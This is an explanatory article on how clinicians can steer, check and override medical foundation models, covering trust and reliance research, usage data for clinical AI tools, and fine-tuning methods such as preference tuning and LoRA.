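# Clinician control over medical foundation models: steering, guideline grounding, override and appropriate trust

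## Clinical foundation models and where a clinician can intervene

A clinical foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model that handles text, or text and images, and is used for medical tasks, sometimes after further training on medical data. Clinicians use these models to ask about diagnoses and treatments and to draft notes, and developers are testing versions that write reports on X-rays and scans. Because clinicians remain responsible for their patients' care, it matters how far they can change or reject a model's output, and whether that control improves their decisions or only increases their confidence in the output.

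Foundation models get their name from how developers build them. *Clinical artificial intelligence applications of vision-language foundation models* (Thirunavukarasu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to AI that developers first pre-train on large volumes of unlabelled data and then fine-tune on labelled data. In pre-training, the model might predict hidden words across an enormous quantity of text. Each attempt slightly adjusts its weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. Fine-tuning continues the process on a smaller set of worked examples, such as questions paired with good answers. A foundation model that handles only text is a large language model, and one that also handles images is a vision-language model.

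The definition leaves medical training optional because general models can outperform specialised clinical products on some tests. In June 2026 researchers from NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin compared GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with two specialised products, UpToDate Expert AI and OpenEvidence. OpenEvidence is a free service that answers clinicians' questions with references to the medical literature. The general models scored higher on all three tests, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*. The margin was very small on 500 questions in the style of the US licensing exam, where Claude scored 90.2% and OpenEvidence 89.6%. It was larger on 500 items that measure agreement with expert clinicians, where the lowest-scoring general model reached 77 points out of 100 and OpenEvidence 62.6.

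OpenEvidence replied that such benchmarks cannot judge clinical tools. TechTarget's *OpenEvidence adds real-time evidence quality grading to AI* reports that the company also accused the researchers of a conflict of interest and of neglecting data contamination, the possibility that the test questions were in a model's training data. Even if the company is right about the benchmarks, a product's medical label is poor evidence that its underlying model is the better one for medicine.

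### How they differ from risk scores and alerts

Hospitals used software to guide decisions long before language models. The American College of Surgeons' NSQIP calculator uses 21 facts about a patient to estimate, before an operation, the risk of death and of various complications. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, use it to show how such software was once checked. Its makers had records of deaths and complications among 1,414,006 patients at 393 hospitals, so they could compare every prediction with what happened. A rule-based alert is simpler still, since it appears whenever a predefined condition is met, such as a prescription that conflicts with a recorded allergy.

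A language model returns prose, which has no single right version. Clinicians have to check it against the evidence and judge whether it is correct, complete and safe, and they do not always agree. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three academic urologists applied the same guidelines to the same transcripts but reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful.

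Unlike a risk score, a drafted note can also fail by leaving something out, such as the advice that a patient with chest pain should come back if the pain returns. Omissions are hard to catch automatically. Across eight designs of AI judge (a model that grades another model's output), the judges did little better than chance at telling an intact note from the same note with one fact missing.

The same 21 entries always give the same NSQIP result, but a foundation model's output can change with the wording of its instructions. In an audit of three commercial AI scribes, which draft notes of a patient's visit, researchers used an AI judge to check for errors. When they changed only the judge's instruction, the share of suspected errors it confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. This shows that the wording around a task can matter as much as the task, but it is an extreme case and concerns a grading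 model, so it doesn't indicate the typical effect of rephrasing a doctor's question.

### One case and five points of intervention

A family doctor sees a two-year-old with a fever of 39 °C and a painful ear, and is thinking about an antibiotic. She types the child's age, temperature and symptoms into a clinical AI tool and asks whether to prescribe. It returns a few paragraphs, with references, recommending that she wait two days and look again. She reads them and decides what to do.

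A person can change the result of this episode at five points: the model's weights, the documents and instructions it receives, the conversation, the displayed output, and the final decision.

The weights belong to the developer. If a model tends to recommend antibiotics too readily because its training text did, someone with access to the weights could fine-tune it on cases in which waiting was correct, but a family doctor cannot do this, nor can her hospital in most places. Few teams have the resources to build a comparable model from scratch, as Thirunavukarasu and colleagues point out, and those that rely on an outside model risk having it changed without notice or withdrawn. Models with openly available weights reduce that dependence. The vendor of a closed product can update the underlying model and keep the product's name, so a doctor who has learned to distrust the tool's advice on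 antibiotics may not notice that she is now using a different model.

Abou Mrad and colleagues use the term "harness" for the instructions, tools and retrieval that surround a model's weights. In retrieval, software searches a document store and passes the relevant passages to the model before it answers. For the feverish child, the answer depends a good deal on whether that store contains the current national guideline on ear infections, an old edition, or another country's guideline. The harness might also include a standing instruction, which the doctor never sees, to prefer the narrowest effective drug.

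Either the developer or the hospital can choose the sources a model uses. OpenEvidence chooses its own, and JAMA Network, the publisher of the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA), licenses content to it. In November 2026, the Mayo Clinic launched a chatbot built on its own medical knowledge base, according to TechTarget's *Mayo Clinic Platform launches AI tool to streamline clinical decision-making*. The chatbot has access to 22 clinical calculators of the older kind, which clinicians can operate by message or by voice. Clinicians sometimes adopt a tool before their hospital does. *Tutte i nodi di OpenEvidence* (2026), a column in the Italian newspaper Avvenire, reports that NYU Langone formally integrated OpenEvidence only after its clinicians had started using it on their own.

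In a conversation with the model, the individual clinician decides which findings to mention, how to phrase the question, and whether to press the model when the answer looks wrong. Her phrasing matters because asking "What dose of amoxicillin for this child?" instead of "Does this child need an antibiotic?" assumes that the child needs one. OpenEvidence accepts both ordinary questions and details of a patient's case (Martyniuk and McNeil, *OpenEvidence*, 2026). MaineHealth, a US health system, advises its doctors not to enter anything that could identify a patient, though (Infobae, *La herramienta de IA que muchos médicos estadounidenses están utilizando*, 2026).

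A clinician's query does not always have the effect she intends. In the exploratory study *Promise or Precaution*, eleven clinicians in six countries searched OpenEvidence on ten common conditions and stated their institution and location in every query. Answers to searches from the United States still aligned better with management guidelines. The study is small and its authors rated the answers themselves, but the pattern is plausible because naming Kenya in a query does not add Kenyan guidelines to the document store. The wording of a query can also sway the answer in ways the clinician does not want. Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence Errs on the Safe Side in a Structured Test*, cite an earlier benchmark in which ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, was susceptible to social anchoring, a shift towards an opinion someone has already voiced. Including a parent's remark that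 a symptom is probably nothing might be enough to cause such a shift.

The developer also controls most of the displayed output, sometimes together with the hospital that integrates the tool into its records system. They decide whether the doctor sees one recommendation or several, whether sources appear beside each claim, and whether advice appears only on request or automatically, as it does in AI Consult, a tool that checks for errors in Kenyan clinics. In July 2026 OpenEvidence added letter grades to its display. Its software checks that the question depends on a clear claim about evidence before rating each cited paper for quality, certainty and relevance. Grades range from A for rigorous systematic reviews to D, which can mean animal data.

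Such a grade could help the doctor see whether the advice to wait rests on good trials or on very little. But the grade applies to the paper, and the answer may still misreport that paper. Khera, Bibbins-Domingo and Ross warned of this in a JAMA editorial in October 2026. Jeannot (2026), in *OpenEvidence*, summarizes them as saying that a reference does not guarantee that the model has interpreted the source properly or that the source applies to the patient.

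The clinician makes the final decision. OpenEvidence's legal notice, which Infobae quotes, states that the service is not meant to replace professional judgement. This decision is in principle the strongest of the five points, because the child gets no antibiotic unless the doctor prescribes one, whatever the developer did to the weights or the display. In practice, its strength depends on whether she can recognise bad advice. With a typical commercial product, she controls only the conversation and the decision, and other people have settled the rest before she opens the page.

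### How widely clinicians use these tools

The best figures on use come from *Clinician Use of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Clinical Information Platform* (Patel, Finlayson and colleagues, JAMA, 15 October 2026). It covers about 271 million queries that 952,008 verified US clinicians, including 556,200 physicians, sent to OpenEvidence between January 2024 and June 2026. The number of clinicians active each month rose from 355 at the start to 703,265 in June 2026. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* reports that the average active user went from 18 queries a month to 39.5. By 2026, about 90% of one month's users came back the next. Multiplying June's active clinicians by 39.5 queries each gives nearly 28 million queries that month. Avvenire, citing the *Financial Times*, gives a count of more than 42 million for October.

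Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, which supplied the data with identifying details removed but did not fund the work. These ties matter less for a count of users and queries than for a study of whether the answers were right, where they would be a serious problem. However, outsiders cannot easily repeat the count.

Clinical decision-making accounted for 51.9% of queries, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. Among physicians' queries, 33.1% concerned treatment and management, and only 13.9% concerned diagnosis. A language model classified the queries, so its errors carry over into these percentages. Jeannot observes that most published evaluations concern diagnosis and exam questions, so it is largely unknown how reliable these tools are for choosing a drug or dose. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert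 Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, have begun to address this gap with a blinded evaluation using 620 questions that physicians in 30 specialties had asked OpenEvidence.

Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) also reports that between 35% and 88% of physicians' questions fell outside their own field, depending on the specialty, with emergency medicine highest. Physicians within ten years of graduation used the platform most relative to their share of the workforce. Physicians therefore tend to consult the tool where they have the least knowledge or experience, which is sensible but makes wrong answers harder to spot and reject. The study cannot show how often wrong answers go unnoticed, because it measured neither the correctness of the answers nor patient outcomes.

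OpenEvidence is only one product, and its users chose it. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covers AI use more broadly, with responses from 1,692 physicians in January and February. Over 80% reported using AI in their work, and nearly 40% used it to summarise research and standards of care, up 26 percentage points from 2024. Physicians interested in AI may have been more likely to respond.

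### Research terms

A vignette is a short written case that stands in for a patient. Jia and colleagues used 60 vignettes that clinicians had written from 30 scenarios. Vignettes let researchers give everyone the same case and set the correct answer in advance, but no real children are treated, so researchers cannot measure health outcomes.

A randomised trial assigns the AI tool by chance, so that apart from luck the two groups differ only in whether they have it. Cluster randomisation assigns whole groups, such as clinics, instead of single patients. Researchers choose it because a doctor who has read the model's answer about one feverish child will remember it when treating the next, even if that child is in the comparison group. Cluster randomisation makes the results less precise, because patients at the same clinic resemble one another and each adds less information. The usual correction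 multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per clinic and ρ is the correlation between patients at the same clinic. With 50 children per clinic and a ρ of 0.05, the factor is 3.45, so 1,000 children provide about as much information as 290 would in a trial that randomised them individually.

Suppose that 40% of feverish children get an antibiotic without the tool and 30% with it. That is a fall of 10 percentage points, or 25% in relative terms. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95 of 100 repetitions of the trial. With 100 individually randomised children in each group, the interval for this fall runs from about −3 to 23 points, so the tool might have had no effect. With 1,000 in each group, it runs from about 6 to 14 points.

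An odds ratio compares odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. Here the odds are 30/70 with the tool and 40/60 without it, so the ratio is 0.64, where 1 would mean no difference. Prescriptions fell by a quarter, from 40% to 30%, but 0.64 is easily misread as a 36% fall. The two percentages are close only when the event is rare.

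## Trust, reliance and how to tell better decisions from greater confidence

Suppose the family doctor accepts the tool's advice on the feverish two-year-old and sends the child home without an antibiotic. An observer can see her decision, but not whether she trusts the tool, how sure she feels, or whether waiting was the right choice. Reliance is what a clinician does with advice, so researchers measure it from decisions. Trust is an attitude towards the model, usually measured by questionnaire. Confidence here means how certain a clinician is of her own decision. Accuracy is the share of decisions that are correct, and it benefits patients, but researchers can more easily ask clinicians about their trust and confidence.

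### Matching trust to capability

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley reviewed how people use automated systems and described two opposite failures. Misuse is relying on automation too much, so that operators monitor it badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that could have helped. They wrote that false alarms commonly cause disuse, often because whoever set the alarm ignored how rare the condition is. For example, if 10 in 1,000 patients have a condition, an alert that catches nine of them and also goes off for 5% of the other 990 produces about 50 false alarms for nine true ones. A nurse who understandably starts ignoring the alert is disusing it.

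*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person achieve her goals when she is uncertain and vulnerable. Her beliefs about the system shape this attitude, which shapes what she intends to do, and she acts on that intention unless something intervenes. For example, a doctor may trust a tool but never open it because the waiting room is full, or doubt the tool but follow it because she doubts herself more. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats trust as neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance.

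Lee and See argue that trust should be calibrated, meaning that it should match what the system can do. This may require less trust. Too much trust can lead to misuse and too little to disuse. They also describe resolution, which is how much trust varies with the system's capability, and specificity, which is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. For example, a doctor may trust the tool on drug doses but not on ear infections. A single question about trust in the tool as a whole cannot measure specificity.

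A speed-dating experiment suggests how poor resolution can be, since a large difference in a model's capability made almost no difference to what people did. In the experiment, whose data Tajima (2026) reanalysed in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, 466 laypeople used a model's advice to predict whether people would want to see their dates again. Their final answers agreed with the model in 64.2% of cases when it was designed to be right half the time, and in 66.4% when it was designed to be right 80% of the time. These figures measure behaviour, not trust, and clinicians may well be more discerning about medical advice than laypeople are about dating predictions.

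### Right or wrong advice, accepted or overridden

Each piece of AI advice can be right or wrong, and the clinician can accept or override it.

| | Clinician accepts | Clinician overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **AI is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

Suppose a tool recommends that a doctor wait rather than prescribe an antibiotic for a feverish child. It is underreliance if she prescribes anyway when waiting is correct, and overreliance if she waits because of the recommendation when the child needs the antibiotic.

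The table leaves out what she would have done without the tool. If she already meant to wait, her agreement with the advice reveals nothing about whether she can judge it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask people to decide first, then see the advice, then decide again. They count only the cases in which the first decision and the advice differ, and compute two rates:

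- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which she switches to the AI's answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where she was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which she keeps her own answer.

A clinician with perfect judgement would score 100% on both measures, while one who always follows the AI would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

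Asking clinicians for an answer before they see the AI's advice has drawbacks. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that many real decisions include no separate first answer, and that people who commit to one may cling to it. A doctor who must write down "antibiotic" before seeing the advice might defend that choice in a way she would not at work. Researchers can avoid this by randomly assigning some clinicians to work without the AI. This shows how accurate unaided clinicians are, but not which individual decisions the advice changed.

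Researchers also disagree about how to count cases in which the doctor and the AI make the same mistake. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments. Ten used the simple four-cell scheme, which counts these cases as overreliance, and another ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach, which leaves them out. Two experiments with identical results could therefore report different amounts of overreliance. Leaving these cases out makes sense if the question is whether the advice changed the doctor's mind. But the patient still gets the wrong treatment, and the AI's agreement may have stopped the doctor from looking further.

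### How persuasion can pass for judgement

In a hypothetical group of 100 patients, each with one correct answer, the clinician and the AI are both right about 60. Only the clinician is right about 10, only the AI is right about 20, and both give the same wrong answer for the other 10. Alone, the clinician gets 70 right and the AI gets 80. The AI's advice can change the clinician's total only in the 30 cases where exactly one of them is right.

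Three interfaces present the same advice differently. With interface A, the clinician switches to the AI's answer in half of those 30 cases, whether or not the AI is right. She gains 10 of the 20 cases that only the AI had right and loses 5 of the 10 that only she had right, so she ends with 60 + 10 + 5 = 75 correct decisions. Interface B is more persuasive, and she switches in 90% of the cases, again whether or not the AI is right, which gives 60 + 18 + 1 = 79. With interface C, she switches in 70% of the cases where the AI is right but only 20% of those where it is wrong, which gives 60 + 14 + 8 = 82.

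With a weaker AI, the clinician and the AI are both right in 50 cases, only the clinician is right in 20, only the AI in 10, and neither in 20. The clinician alone still gets 70 right, but the AI alone gets 60.

| | Switches when only the AI is right | Switches when only the clinician is right | Correct with the stronger AI | Correct with the weaker AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | – | – | 70 | 70 |
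| Interface A | 50% | 50% | 75 | 65 |
| Interface B | 90% | 90% | 79 | 61 |
| Interface C | 70% | 20% | 82 | 73 |
| AI alone | – | – | 80 | 60 |

B looks like a success with the stronger AI, where it scores nine points above the unaided clinician, but with the weaker AI it scores nine points below her and is the worst of the three. Her judgement is the same in both columns. B moves her towards the AI's accuracy, whether that is higher or lower than her own. Only C helps her tell good advice from bad and makes her more accurate with both models.

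Let *c* be the number of cases only the clinician gets right and *a* the number only the AI gets right. If she switches to the AI's answer at the same rate *r* in both groups, her total is her unaided score plus *r*(*a* − *c*). Persuading her to switch therefore helps when the AI is more accurate than she is and does harm when it is less accurate. Tajima's simulation of clinical errors includes an equivalent formula, in which the error rate is *R*(1 − *A*) + (1 − *R*)(1 − *p*), where *R* is the chance of following the AI, *A* the AI's accuracy and *p* the clinician's. With *R* = 0.9, *A* = 0.8 and *p* = 0.7, the error rate is 21%, the same as for interface B. The formula cannot produce interface C's result because it assumes that the clinician is equally likely to follow the AI whether it is right or wrong.

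Because vendors can swap the model behind a product, a trial that found B beneficial in spring might no longer hold by autumn.

Common measures of reliance would not reveal the problem either. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the formula for the agreement fraction, which is the share of all final decisions that match the AI's advice. With the stronger AI, it is 85% for A, 97% for B and 86% for C, so clinicians appear to rely on the AI most with B and almost equally with A and C. The switch fraction, which counts only cases where the clinician initially disagreed with the AI, is 50%, 90% and 53%. Clinicians using C switch about as often as those using A but get seven more cases right, because they choose better when to switch.

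*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) objects to the four-cell definition. One problem is that the definition can give contradictory diagnoses, as it does for interface B. With the stronger AI, the clinician gets 79 cases right but could have got 80 by accepting every answer, so she seems to rely on the AI too little. But in nine of the 11 cases she could have got right and didn't, she gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one, so she seems to rely on it too much. The definition also depends on hindsight. If a doctor knows that the AI is right about 90% of children like this one and that she is right about 60%, she is sensible to follow it, even when it turns out to be wrong.

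Their alternative is to compare the clinician with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and makes the best use of it. They divide her shortfall into the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely and the loss from following it in the wrong cases. In the example with the stronger AI, the highest possible score is 90 if the available information always reveals who is right. With A she switches 15 times. An ideal decision-maker allowed 15 switches would use them all where only the AI is right and get 85. So the clinician loses five points by switching too rarely and ten by switching in the wrong cases. With C she loses four points in each way.

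For B the figures are seven and four. Its users choose less well than C's, but these figures don't show it because people who switch nearly every time have few choices left to get wrong. Guo and colleagues' split is more informative than a single accuracy figure and answers the objection about hindsight, but it still needs to be read alongside the separate switching rates for right and wrong advice.

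*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment on advice from an AI that draws on more than one kind of data. Adding written explanations raised participants' appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. However, the effect of explanations on how often participants followed the AI did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice, and participants overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without them (40.0%). The researchers warn against reading the gain as a better ability to tell right advice from wrong. Their data don't rule out a small improvement in that ability, but a general increase in following the AI is enough to explain the higher score.

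### When attitudes and decisions come apart

A trust questionnaire can't replace counting how often clinicians override a model, because self-reported reliance only partly predicts behavior. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who described themselves as more reliant on an AI system followed its advice more often, but the correlation was 0.425. Their questionnaire answers explained about 18% of the variation in how often they followed the advice.

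Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) measured trust and decisions case by case in a pilot study, *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*. They gave 59 registered nurses and nine physicians 21 written cases each, every one with a diagnosis and recommendation generated by a language model. In this planted-error trial, the researchers had deliberately made 11 of the 21 recommendations wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation and rated, from 1 to 7, how far they trusted it, how transparent they found it and how likely they were to act on it. They then learned whether it was right, and gained or lost ten points.

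The average of the three ratings was about 0.8 points lower for wrong recommendations than for right ones, after adjustment for other factors. Yet participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748) and rejected 16% of the right ones (112 of 680). The researchers counted a decision as a rejection if the participant failed to record it within 45 seconds. Excluding these unrecorded decisions, participants accepted 52% of wrong recommendations and rejected 13% of right ones.

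Participants had some ability to tell good advice from bad. They accepted 84% of right recommendations but also 50% of wrong ones. Overall, they accepted right advice or rejected wrong advice in 66% of their decisions, compared with 48% if they had accepted everything and 52% if they had rejected everything.

The nurses and physicians in the pilot accepted a great deal of wrong advice even though their average trust in it was lower, so a difference in average trust can be falsely reassuring. The results don't establish that participants accepted advice they distrusted. The lower average could come from those who rejected the wrong advice, while those who accepted it trusted it completely. Choudhury and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether each person's trust in a recommendation predicted that person's decision about it.

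The 50% rate is unlikely to carry over to a clinic. The AI was wrong more often than right, and a correction followed every case, which should have made participants unusually suspicious. But the participants came from a paid online panel, nobody checked their credentials, and diagnosing from a written case is not most nurses' job. They also did not give their own answer before seeing the advice, so it is impossible to know how many of the 374 acceptances replaced a correct judgement.

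Confidence can mislead in a similar way. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that underlines possible signs of autism in a child's records and suggests a diagnosis. The tool uses BioBERT, a non-conversational language model that labels sentences. Twenty-one clinicians and trainees each reviewed four real cases, two with the tool and two without, and decided whether to refer the child for an autism evaluation.

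Participants made the right decision 57% of the time with the tool and 67% without it. Their average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 2, was higher with the tool (1.33) than without it (1.09). Neither difference reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, though the difference in confidence came close (*p* = 0.058). When the tool's suggestion was wrong, participants' accuracy was 40% and their confidence averaged 1.40, compared with 62.5% and 1.31 when it was right.

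Participants made only ten decisions with a wrong suggestion on the screen. All ten concerned one of two children, whose records may have been harder to read. One of those records also contained a sentence, left in by mistake, stating that the child had autism. Leroy and colleagues emphasize that trainees were never right when the tool was wrong, but trainees made only four such decisions. Even if those four were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the trainees' accuracy would run from zero to 60%.

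The study's conclusion that the tool can help inexperienced clinicians is weaker still. It rests on trainees doing better when the tool's suggestion was right than when it was wrong, which doesn't show that they did better with the tool than without it. Trainees were right in 55% of decisions with the tool and 65% without it. The study is best read as a warning that confidence and accuracy can move in opposite directions, not as an estimate of how often they do.

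### What a study has to measure

Most research on clinicians and AI could not have detected such a split. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 health professionals. Of these, 33 measured performance, 20 measured attitudes such as trust, and 18 measured what clinicians did with the advice. Only five measured all three. Among the 18 studies of behaviour, the most common measure was plain agreement with the AI, which would have ranked interface B first in the worked example.

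The review also found that clinicians with more favourable attitudes towards AI tended to accept more of its recommendations, but no study had tested whether those attitudes improved their decisions. Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings, and only three used large language models. The search ended in May 2025, so the review misses the newest trials. General research on human–AI decisions cannot supply the missing evidence on clinicians, since 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices.

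Jackson and colleagues recommend measuring attitudes, actions and performance together, and assessing performance for the clinician alone, the AI alone and the two combined. That is the right starting point. For a tool that advises on ear infections, evaluators would record what doctors decide without the advice, either before they see it or in a randomly assigned comparison group, and check each of the tool's recommendations against a reference answer.

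The study would then have to report acceptance separately for right and wrong advice, because a single rate cannot distinguish B from C. It also needs enough wrong advice to measure how often doctors accept it. If the tool is right 90% of the time and each doctor sees 20 children, each doctor will get only about two wrong recommendations, so researchers often plant errors.

All of this concerns reliance. To study trust, researchers also have to ask doctors to rate their trust in the advice for each case, before they learn the outcome, and then check whether each doctor overrides the advice she rated lowest. They should ask about confidence separately, since a doctor can be sure of her decision because she distrusts the tool.

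Finally, a study has to vary the AI's capability, either between models or between kinds of case. High trust may be appropriate for a good model, but a study of that model alone cannot show whether trust would drop with a bad one. In the worked example, clinicians using interface C switch in 16 of the 30 decisive cases with the stronger AI and in 11 of 30 with the weaker one. Those using interface B switch in 27 of 30 with either AI.

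## Control by changing the model: fine-tuning, internal steering and editable output

Correcting a model before a clinician sees its answer leaves her with fewer errors to catch. The developer could retrain the model, adjust its internal signals while it writes, or let the clinician correct the answer piece by piece. All three methods aim at controllability, the degree to which a person can change a model's output in the intended way without also changing it in other ways. A change meant to make a model less likely to recommend antibiotics for ear infections would fall short if it also made the model less likely to recommend them for meningitis.

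### How training changes a model

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on questions paired with good answers. Software computes the model's probability for each word of the answer, then adjusts the model's weights to make those words more probable.

Preference tuning also uses answers that developers don't want. A common form is direct preference optimization, which Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, compared with supervised fine-tuning alone. For each prompt, training lowers this quantity:

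loss = −log σ(β[log(p₊/q₊) − log(p₋/q₋)])

Here p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities that the model gives to the preferred and the rejected answer, and q₊ and q₋ are the probabilities it gave them before preference tuning. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how closely the model stays to its starting point. At the start, the ratios p₊/q₊ and p₋/q₋ are both 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of "wait two days" and halves that of "prescribe now", the loss falls to 0.41 when β is 0.5. The method suits judgements where both answers are plausible, such as how ill a child must be before the model recommends treatment.

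Both methods can change every weight, which takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. A layer of the model multiplies its input by a large table of numbers, the matrix W, which LoRA replaces with

W′ = W + BA

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, and the developer chooses a rank of 16. A then condenses the 4,096 input numbers to 16, and B expands those 16 back to 4,096. Together A and B hold 131,072 numbers, 0.78% of the 16.8 million in W. B starts as all zeros, so the model behaves as before until training begins. After training, a hospital could store A and B as a small file, remove them to get the original model back, or swap in another pair for a different department. A and B act on every input that passes through the layer, so their small size doesn't make their effect narrow.

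Savage and colleagues trained two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with preference tuning. One task was to recognise urinary tract infections, defined as white blood cells in the urine together with urinary symptoms. They scored the models by F1, which reaches 1 only if the model finds every true case and raises no false alarms. Supervised fine-tuning on 300 examples raised Llama 3's score from 0.63 to 0.98.

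Sorting patients' messages was harder because the criteria were less explicit. Savage alone had labelled each message as urgent or not, and as a job for a physician or a medical assistant. After both kinds of tuning, Llama 3's score for choosing the right person rose from 0.55 to 0.74, and its score for urgency rose from 0.81 to 0.91. Mistral's urgency score fell from 0.88 to 0.85 with the same training data.

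Training of this kind can set a format, a tone, a specialty's writing habits or a threshold for action, but it can't guarantee any of them for the next patient because it only makes some words more probable than others. Clinicians can't tell from an F1 score of 0.91 which urgent message the model will miss. Training can also change behaviour unintentionally. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) tested 61 language models on medical tasks in *Medmarks* and noticed that medically fine-tuned models were more likely to ignore instructions about answer format. A hospital that needs to be certain, for example, that no child with a recorded penicillin allergy gets amoxicillin still needs a rule-based alert outside the model.

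### Who can retrain a model

Fine-tuning small models takes little computing. Savage and colleagues used a single graphics processor, on which 1,000 training steps for the infection task took about 20 minutes with supervised fine-tuning and 50 minutes with preference tuning. Labeling took more work, since Savage graded 2,400 patient messages for the sorting task.

Access to the weights is the greater obstacle. The companies that make the strongest models do not release the weights, and at most let customers order a fine-tuned copy. OpenAI closed that service on 7 May 2026 to organisations that had never used it, and on 2 July to those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Remaining customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027, according to a company notice that a customer quotes in the forum post *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*. Existing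 fine-tuned models will run until OpenAI retires their base models, so OpenAI decides how long a hospital can use its customised model.

*OpenAI launches suite of AI tools for hospitals, health systems* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that hospitals can connect OpenAI's ChatGPT for Healthcare to their own policies and care pathways, and use templates for discharge summaries and letters. These settings change the software around the model, not its weights. The makers of AI Consult, the error-checking tool in Kenyan clinics, likewise chose prompting over fine-tuning.

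Hospitals have more freedom with open models. The newest is MedGemma 2, which Google launched in early December 2026 for developers of clinical tools, according to *Google deepens clinical AI push with new open model for developers* (Hughes, 2026). *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes a European university hospital that runs the open model Qwen3-235B on its own premises, where 1,028 people used it over five months. The hospital gives the model local knowledge by retrieving it from its own documents.

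*Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* reports results from models built on hospital notes from NYU. Predicting outcomes such as readmission required explicit fine-tuning, even after pre-training on clinical text. The exception was mortality, which models could predict well without fine-tuning.

Individual clinicians almost never change a model's weights themselves. They can influence the weights mainly by supplying or checking training data. Clinicians did this for MeditronFO, a family of open medical models from the Swiss university EPFL, according to IO+'s *EPFL launches the world's first fully open medical LLMs* (2026). But the clinician who labels the data is seldom the one who later reads the model's answer. If a clinic adopted Savage's sorting model, for example, one doctor's idea of urgency would apply to all of his colleagues' patients.

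### Whether medical training still helps

Comparing a medical model with the general model it was built from gives a fairer measure of medical training than comparing it with an older general model. Medical models once seemed clearly better partly because of the second kind of comparison. On MedQA, a set of licensing exam questions, Google's general model Flan-PaLM scored 67.6% and its medical model Med-PaLM 2 later scored 86.5%, according to the systematic review *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Adaptation of Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making*. But Med-PaLM 2 was also built on a newer general model, so medical training can't account for the whole 19-point gain.

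Warner and colleagues made such comparisons using a win rate, which reflects how often a model beats the others across many benchmarks. In *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026) compared average accuracy on eight existing question sets and on MR-Bench, a test they built from 1,000 hospital admissions. In MR-Bench, a model reads a patient's diagnoses and history and has to pick, from eight options, the drugs or procedures the patient received.

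| General model → medical version | Test | General | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B → MedGemma 27B | Warner and colleagues, verifiable answers (win rate) | 0.461 | 0.502 |
| Qwen3 235B → Baichuan-M3 | Warner and colleagues, verifiable answers (win rate) | 0.603 | 0.598 |
| Qwen3 235B → Baichuan-M3 | Warner and colleagues, open-ended answers (win rate) | 0.516 | 0.568 |
| Gemma 3 4B → MedGemma 4B | Ren and colleagues, question sets (accuracy) | 0.440 | 0.516 |
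| Gemma 3 4B → MedGemma 4B | Ren and colleagues, hospital records (accuracy) | 0.371 | 0.269 |
| Llama 3.1 8B → HuatuoGPT-o1 8B | Ren and colleagues, hospital records (accuracy) | 0.285 | 0.373 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B → HuatuoGPT-o1 7B | Ren and colleagues, hospital records (accuracy) | 0.404 | 0.410 |

Training models on medical data still usually raises their exam scores. In *Tug of Watts* (2026), fine-tuning raised Qwen3-14B's score on medical questions from 74.7% to 81.0%, and IO+ reports a gain of 6.6 percentage points for the best MeditronFO model. However, *Generalist large language models in a specialized world*, a study of Italian medical exams, found no notable gain from fine-tuning on medical data.

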